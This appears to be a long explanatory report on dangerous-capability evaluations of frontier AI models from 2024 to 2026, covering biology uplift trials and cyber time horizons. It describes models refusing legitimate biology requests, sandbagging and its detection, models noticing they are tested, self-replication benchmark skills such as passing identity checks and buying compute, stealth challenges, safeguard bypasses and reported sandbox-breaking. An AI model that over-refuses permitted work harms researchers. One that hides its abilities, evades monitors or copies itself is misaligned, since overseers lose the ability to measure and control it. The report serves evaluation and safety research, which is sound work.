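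In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It left open whether the model had also reached the critical level. The company released the model with added safeguards, and further analysis then placed it below the critical level. By November the company had rewritten the definition of that level, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach even the alert threshold. The old definition referred to significant help for a "low-resourced actor" and a substantial increase in that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one requires additional expected harm "at severe scale" in specific scenarios. Google DeepMind considers the new definition better matched to real-world harm,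 and it may well be, but the change makes the two models' results hard to compare.

Google DeepMind found no significant difference in persuasiveness between its last two generations of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It recruited 610 people online and measured whether talking to a model changed their opinions, their donations or their willingness to sign a petition. Both models did better than flashcards of common arguments on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, apparently without becoming more effective, so an evaluator who counted only the techniques would have reported a growing danger.

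The self-reasoning tests grew into eleven challenges on situational awareness and four on stealth. In one challenge, the agent has to find and change a setting that limits how much it can write at a time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company could not rule out in its summary that the model had reached various thresholds. Google DeepMind uses "cannot rule out" when its evidence doesn't exclude a critical level, and it then applies safeguards as though the model had reached it.

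Google DeepMind did not confirm that any model had reached a critical level in 2025, so the earliest forecast dates look slightly too early, though Deep Think came close enough that the company needed more study to decide. The 2027 dates were still open in late 2026 and looked reasonable. The forecasts can't be scored more strictly because the superforecasters gave their dates months before the first version of the Framework appeared, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists three revisions since then. In April 2026 the company introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained in an update to an earlier post. Learning from such forecasts requires fixing the wording of the question and keeping a copy of the test.

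### Self-replication: from 5% to 60%

Self-proliferation has no critical level of its own in the 2025 version of the Framework, but Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested much the same ability. Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 evaluations of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud computer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

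These later passes show that the tasks were possible. The scores also rose as models improved in other ways. For example, success at software tasks that take a person at least an hour went from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. The low scores of 2023 therefore probably reflected a real lack of ability. UK AISI only began evaluating models in November 2023, so it must have tested the early-2023 model retrospectively. Evaluators who write a test late can still recover some of the earlier scores by running it on old models, if those remain available.

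Despite the 60% figure, UK AISI considered it unlikely that a model could replicate itself in the real world. It stressed that the tasks are simplified and that a real attempt would have to chain several of them together without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. The best models were also weaker at the later stages (copying themselves onto a new computer and staying there) than at obtaining money and computing power. UK AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

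### What can support a test in advance

Evaluators have several ways to check a test before any model passes it, and these answer different doubts.

Validation usually starts with specialists judging the tasks. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and split each into phases. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. The company and an outside partner then wrote challenges around the skills that mattered most. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble work that real attackers find expensive, but weaker evidence about AI, because the specialists know how people attack and can only guess which steps will be easy for a model. The Frontier Model Forum also relies on experts both to choose the relevant abilities and to set the difficulty, so if they misunderstand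 the threat, the mistake would affect both.

Specialists can also attempt the tasks. If a skilled person can finish a task, it isn't broken, and the time they take can be used to compare it with other tasks. For AI research, Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take human engineers several hours each. Deep Think averaged 0.96 on a scale normalised to a human-written solution, and the company still judged it to be below the critical levels. That judgement is defensible, because a few well-specified problems are a small part of a researcher's job, but it means that matching humans on the test did not mark the point of danger. Timing specialists is also less common than this may suggest. UK AISI's figures for the length of cyber tasks, for example, come from experts' estimates of how long the work would take.

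Weaker models' results can support a test's validity if they score lower on tasks labelled harder, because a badly written test wouldn't usually produce that pattern. On Google DeepMind's main set of cyber challenges, Deep Think solved 6 of 8 easy ones (75%), 17 of 28 medium ones (61%) and 4 of 12 hard ones (33%), so the labels evidently track something that makes the work harder for a model. But the pattern doesn't show what level of difficulty indicates a dangerous capability, and the 13 newer challenges had no such evidence at first because the only published score was zero.

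A positive control is a sample that should test positive, which a laboratory runs to check that its equipment works. The equivalent here would be a model that evaluators had trained on the dangerous skill. If that model also failed, they would know that the tasks or the tools were at fault. If it passed, they would know that the test can detect the skill, though a model trained on examples may behave quite differently from one that acquires the skill in general training. The method requires someone to build a dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it also needs examples to train on, which nobody has for attacks that humans have yet to invent.

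UK AISI has tried a safer variation, in which researchers get a model to hide an ability it is known to have and check whether they can tell. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. With small models, a detector that read the model's internal activity worked well on easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only its written output did worse as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a multistep task with tools. Sandbagging was harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform.

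Finally, evaluators can wait and see whether their predictions come true. In principle this is the strongest evidence, but it arrives after the decisions it should have informed, and it is often ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber alert meant only that a later model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the alert isn't refuted by Gemini 3 Pro staying below that level. If a model reached the critical level without an earlier alert, the tests would clearly have failed. But if a developer restricts a model after a bad result and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the test may have been wrong.

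Together these checks can establish that a test is possible to pass, relevant and sensitive to improvement before any frontier model passes it. They don't establish how high a score is dangerous. To set that threshold, evaluators need evidence from outside the test, such as the laboratory trials that compare novices with and without a model.

### Why failure doesn't prove inability

A sound test can still score a model at zero on something it can do. GPT-4 Turbo's score for exploiting memory flaws rose from 5% to 71% entirely because of a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The checks on the tasks would not have shown that the first score was too low, because nothing was wrong with the tasks.

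Most gains are smaller but still matter. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its own cyber tests and raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The better scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text that the ordinary one needed, so an attacker could get the same result far more cheaply. On SWE-bench, a public test of software repair, the advantage of the best outside scaffolds peaked at almost 40% in late 2024. Historically, even the newest model with a basic scaffold had not matched the best system built on its predecessor. A developer that tests with basic tools may therefore underestimate its model by more than a generation. The gap had narrowed by 2025, but UK AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds now mattered less or the benchmark was running out of hard problems.

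The number of attempts matters too. Google DeepMind runs between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counts it as solved if any of them succeeds. Suppose the model never succeeds in n attempts. The highest success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For 10 attempts p is about 26%, and for 200 it is about 1.5%. At a success rate of 1.5%, an attacker who can try a thousand times unnoticed would almost certainly succeed at least once. Many attacks allow only one or two tries, so repeated failure in tests is more reassuring for those than for tasks like searching a downloaded program for flaws.

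Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything a model can do. But they distinguish misuse from the risk of a model acting on its own. To judge misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could, and they can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training or by training a version for the harmful task. This is feasible against amateurs but much harder against a state, and the advantage mostly disappears if anyone can download the model. A model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

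A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz reports that Argon was much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models were, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. When UK AISI published its trends report, it had not caught any model intentionally sandbagging during its test runs.

### Predicting the first pass

A score of zero would be less worrying if researchers could predict from weaker models when a stronger one will pass. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers have tried to do this in two ways. Some extrapolate from small models to large ones, but this often fails. Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 ordinary tasks followed a smooth curve. Others extrapolate from each generation to the next, as the 2025 work on forecasting agents does. Phuong's bits of assistance suit both approaches because they can fall steadily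 while the success rate is still zero.

Both approaches need a quantity that changes smoothly and assume that elicitation improves at a steady rate. Barnett and Thiergart doubt the second assumption in particular, because a better scaffold can improve results suddenly. A forecaster who had plotted GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score against computing power would have underestimated what GPT-4 Turbo itself could already do with a better scaffold.

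Forecasting a score is also easier than forecasting a danger. In the summer of 2025, someone could reasonably have predicted that Gemini's score of 6 out of 12 would rise to nearly 12 within a year. That prediction would have been right, but almost no help in predicting performance on the 13 harder challenges, where the same model scored zero. Those challenges have several stages, and under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that completes every stage but the last gets the same score as one that never breaks in. Publishing which stages each model completes, and how much help it needed with the rest, would let outsiders track progress before the first complete attack.

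## Biology tests from 2024 to 2026: high scores and uncertain danger

In biology, evaluators have scored models and have also given them to people and counted how many succeeded. These counts are the kind of outside evidence that a danger threshold needs. Most of this work concerns the threat of a person with little training asking a model for help making a biological weapon.

### OpenAI's early warning trial

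OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people, run as a possible "tripwire" to signal the need for further testing. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing which had been written with GPT-4's help.

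GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the tasks feel easier. OpenAI concluded that the model provided "at most a mild uplift". Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that models help experts more.

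The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. With n people on each side, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With 25 people in each group, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.8 standard deviations. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points, a true gain of 0.88 points would have reached statistical significance only about one time in three. Halving the smallest detectable effect requires four times as many people.

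Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that OpenAI's conclusion may have overstated its results. He made the same criticism of a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND had announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it had looked specifically at whether models helped people write a plan.

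OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know how large a gain would have to be to matter, and that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. It also noticed that participants found relevant scientific papers online more easily than expected. A model therefore adds little by only retrieving information, but becomes dangerous if it helps people use information they could already find.

### Models overtake the experts on paper

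UK AISI has tested models on several skills, progressively closer to laboratory work. It began with two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry, covering experiment design, techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models scored well below these experts in 2022 and first passed them in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored about 1.6 times the experts' biology score, or roughly 61%.

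In a harder test, a model writes complete instructions for an experiment, and graders mark them from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 means the instructions lack something essential. Models first wrote feasible instructions in late 2024, and UK AISI tested some of the instructions in a laboratory to check that the marks were valid.

UK AISI also gave this writing task to people without expertise, asking for a plan to recover a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, not the probability of success. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone,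 multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to 34%. If 50% succeed, it rises to 82%. The effect is large in both cases, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many people could write a feasible plan.

A plan is of limited use to someone who cannot tell why an experiment failed, so UK AISI asks models to diagnose common laboratory problems. A model first beat human experts at this in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that UK AISI tested could beat them. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. Models took longer to become useful on questions with photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish, but they overtook experts on these too in mid-2025.

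The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by the non-profit SecureBio, focuses on the same skill. It has 322 troubleshooting questions meant to be hard to answer from a textbook. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who later ran a laboratory trial recalled that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. He wrote that this result left it unclear whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

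The same doubt applies to all these scores. The UK AI Security Institute itself cautioned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. In the institute's own studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the institute has published few details, and the novices who used the model more may also have been more determined.

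### Stronger safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the level 3 protections described in its Responsible Scaling Policy, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think followed in August. According to Hindustan Times, all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices such help.

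Companies had been relying on their models' failures as evidence of safety. If a model answers biology questions worse than a biologist does, it probably can't replace one. Once it does better, its scores no longer suggest that it is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous either. Finding out requires measuring what people can do with the model in a laboratory, which takes months. The largest such trial started the month after Anthropic's decision and ended the month after OpenAI's, but its results didn't come out until February 2026.

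A company can reasonably act before it knows whether its model is dangerous. If safeguards cost C and would prevent harm worth H from a dangerous model, they are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds C/H. If the harm is a hundred times the cost, any chance above 1% is enough. This reasoning supports filters on biological questions much more easily than stopping development, because filters cost far less.

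However, the filters mostly hinder legitimate biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its Fable 5 model blocked by about 85%, to reduce false alarms. The company had therefore been blocking several requests it later judged acceptable for every one it still wanted to stop. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, though it still blocked most biology research tasks. An older model, Opus 5, answers the requests that Fable blocks. Life sciences organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same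 underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions.

UK AISI tested the safeguards on biological questions in two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick that got past the earlier model's safeguards, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method for the later model. The later model's safeguards would probably stop most novices working alone, although UK AISI has found a way through the safeguards of every system it has tested.

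Safeguards can also be switched on without covering everyone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left its biological-weapon filters out of exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

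Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that began in June 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were switched off.

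Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

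Four people in the model group completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

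Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the true effect is positive at 85.5%. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend, which is fair, but the results don't demonstrate a benefit.

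It makes sense that the models helped with growing cells, since that task mainly required step-by-step instructions. Assembling DNA required participants to analyse genetic sequences and pick the right materials, and the models often got these wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, people who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

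### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

Another experiment published the same month makes the contrast clearer, because it also compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others. On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

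| Study | What people had to do | Effect of having a model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer research tasks in writing | +0.25 (students) and +0.88 (experts) points out of 10 for accuracy | Not statistically significant |
| UK AISI | Write a feasible laboratory plan | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
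| Hong and colleagues | Carry out laboratory tasks | 1.42 times the chance of success on a typical task | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The rows use different measures, so the numerical differences between them are not meaningful. But they consistently show that by 2025 models helped novices a great deal with written work and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary comparing the two February studies, describes them as the most rigorous attempts yet to ground this debate in empirical evidence.

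One explanation is that written tests overstate the danger because they leave out the hard part. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, what to photograph or when an answer is wrong. Even on written tests, people miss much of what a model can offer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, while recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. In Active Site's laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Some newer tests have the same limitation by design. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), for instance, measures how well models plan a common laboratory procedure but, by its own account, doesn't directly measure whether they improve results at the bench.

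The hands-on work in the trial was difficult, but the trial left out other obstacles that a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine their separate tasks into one project. Completing all the tasks would not have shown that someone could set up a working laboratory, let alone make a weapon.

The other reading is that the trial was too small and its models too old for the result to be reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were so low that three more successes in the model group would have raised its success rate from 0.8 times the internet group's to about 1.4 times. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds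 of success, and a 73% chance if models had tripled them.

The age of the models matters more. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in August. Almost eight months passed between the first session and publication. At the rates of progress mentioned earlier, the length of task a model can complete would have doubled once or twice in that time. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

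### A second look at the failures

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand.

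Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the model group had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original analysis had suggested a rate of 21%, which made lack of manual skill look like the main barrier. It had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

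So bad advice accounted for some of the failures that readers had attributed to poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence. But it gives the trial's critics a specific reason, which they previously lacked, to expect a larger effect from newer models.

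Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But the other two core tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected, so inexperience was a serious barrier for at least some of the work.

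Machines could also take over part of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Its first drafts contained programming errors, which it corrected after seeing the error messages, and the robot then completed the procedure in all three runs. This is a very small sample, and the robot did one routine procedure in a professional laboratory. Still, it shows that models can now do more than advise people who do all the work themselves, which is the use the Active Site trial tested. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a similar point about biological design software, parts of which AI agents can now operate on their own.

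The Active Site trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't give untrained people a large advantage in the laboratory. So the safeguards of 2025 probably came before the danger they were meant to prevent, at least the danger from novices. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Repeating it with current models would provide better evidence, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial as of November 2026.

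The old result still matters for open-weight models, which lack enforceable safeguards. According to external data cited by UK AISI, open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months. If that holds for biology, then by the spring of 2026 anyone could have downloaded a model about as capable as those in the trial.

### How much uplift would be dangerous?

Repeating the trial would not settle how large an effect should worry anyone, a question OpenAI raised in 2024. The companies' thresholds don't settle it either, because they refer only to "significant" or "meaningful" help.

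The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to connect the two. Before the results were known, subject specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both rates and the advantage from having a model. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that models made success five times as likely. Their earlier overestimates are a reason for caution about this forecast, but it does express a threshold in terms of harm.

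Part of the disagreement is about attackers and has little to do with AI. David Manheim, who founded a group that studies long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the biological training. Even modest help from a model could be dangerous if attackers mainly lack skill, but much more help would change little if almost nobody wants to try. A laboratory trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, because its participants are paid to try.

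### From novices to experts

By late 2026 Anthropic was also testing for a more demanding threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Because specialists are the relevant users for this threshold, Anthropic gave teams of them access to Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours and had graders assess their reports. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants in that scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

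Despite this, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will catch a sudden improvement in advance.

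He has a point, particularly as the threshold has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Google DeepMind had already rewritten its biological threshold in 2025, which made its models' results hard to compare. If a developer also never says what result would cross its threshold, outsiders can't check whether a new model is closer to danger than the last.

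Experts also need attention because some may already be misusing models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. GovAI warns that such people, who already know how to handle cells, might use a chatbot to analyse data or to try many more designs than before. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so even a much larger version of their trial would not show how much a model could help an expert.

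## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, 2023 to 2026

Cybersecurity tests can get much closer than biology tests to the harm that worries people, because a model can break into a simulated network without hurting anyone, and a program can check whether it succeeded. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models in this way since late 2023. Its results now cover three years of models, enough to compare its forecasts with what happened.

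### The task suite

The institute started with short, self-contained capture-the-flag tasks. By May 2026 it had 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder, and two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, had helped write the advanced ones. The levels reflect the experience a person would need, from less than a year in the field for an apprentice-level task to typically more than ten years for an expert-level one.

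In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later the best models completed about 50% of them, and UK AISI had tested the first model that could complete even one expert-level task. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and 99% on the practitioner tasks one level down. The set of tasks may have changed over this period, but no plausible change would explain a rise of that size.

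### From success rates to a time horizon

A percentage depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite, so a time horizon is easier to compare across models and with other testers' results.

To calculate one, the institute needs to know how long each task would take a human expert. In 2025 it relied on specialists' estimates. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and still used estimates for the rest. Timing is more objective, but experts differ in speed, and the institute had only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

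Each model then attempts the tasks, and the institute works out how its success rate falls as they get longer. It took its method from METR, which fits an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log2(t/h))).

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b measures how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h · 2^(−1.39/b). If b is 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of h, so a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

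The institute now focuses on the 80% horizon. It estimated, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite, and only if the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

The institute imposes this limit so that it can compare models over time. Models generally do better with more tokens, so if the institute had let budgets grow from year to year, it couldn't have told whether results improved because of better models or longer attempts. By 2026 it also needed the limit to calculate a horizon at all, because the newest models succeeded too often without it.

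The limit makes every horizon too short, as the institute acknowledges, and so does its use of a simple scaffold. The limit probably also makes progress look too slow, because recent models gain more from a large budget than older ones did, so a fixed limit hides more of their ability. A separate AISI study published in the summer of 2026 found that raising the limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A fixed limit is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but anyone planning a defence needs to know what an attacker could do with whatever budget the attacker has.

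### Eight months, then 4.7, then off the scale

Once it has a horizon for each of the leading models, the institute fits a curve of steady doubling,

H = H0 · 2^(m/D),

where H0 is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then and D is the doubling time.

In its 2025 trends report, the institute said that the 50% horizon had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so it already suspected that progress might be faster. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months.

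Some of the apparent acceleration may come from differences in method between the two estimates. The later one starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It also uses timings of experts for part of the suite. But leaving out any one model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on software tasks imply 4.2 months over the same period.

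Two models then exceeded both trends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute first reported on in April 2026, completed the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. These tasks take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the token limit.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at 4.7 months each. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the trend would have reached eight hours in roughly late summer 2027. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, but even if the best one had twice its horizon, the trend would have reached eight hours in spring 2027, a year later than the event.

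It is impossible to say how far the two models exceeded the trend. When a model almost never fails, its results show that h is large, but not how large or how steeply its success rate would fall on longer tasks. The institute recalculated each horizon a thousand times on random selections of tasks and attempts, and the upper limits for these two models were far above the estimates. There were also only six long tasks, so adding a few that models happened to find hard could have lowered the estimates. In May the institute said it was unclear whether the two results were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one.

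The suite was saturated, so it could no longer be used to argue that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. That argument needs a test that the model fails. The institute had published a template for it in November 2024, as part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting).

A long horizon may also not mean much outside the suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do because they favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He finds that models doing software and research work inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks than the charts suggest. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, since an attacker who wants an administrator's password either gets it or doesn't. But it does apply to all the steps before that, which the short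 tasks leave out.

### Whole networks: "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole attack. In 2025 the institute published results for the first three of the nine stages in one of its ranges. It had tested models on each stage separately. The models increasingly completed the easiest stage but seldom completed the other two.

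It then tested models on two ranges designed with SpecterOps, an American security company. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which The Decoder reports would take human experts about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In both, the model starts with some access to the network, and nobody defends the network. The institute published tests of seven models on these ranges in early 2026. No publicly released model had completed either range until April.

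Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". GPT-5.5 was next, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, this gap is weak evidence that one model is better than the other. If both had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

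The results on "Cooling Tower" are clearer. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who examined the model in April and then waited for the next release would have been wrong about its capabilities within weeks, which is a problem for testing schedules that depend on new releases.

AISI reported in April that the first checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, and that its failure didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems. The model had hardly been tested on those systems, which were the main purpose of the range.

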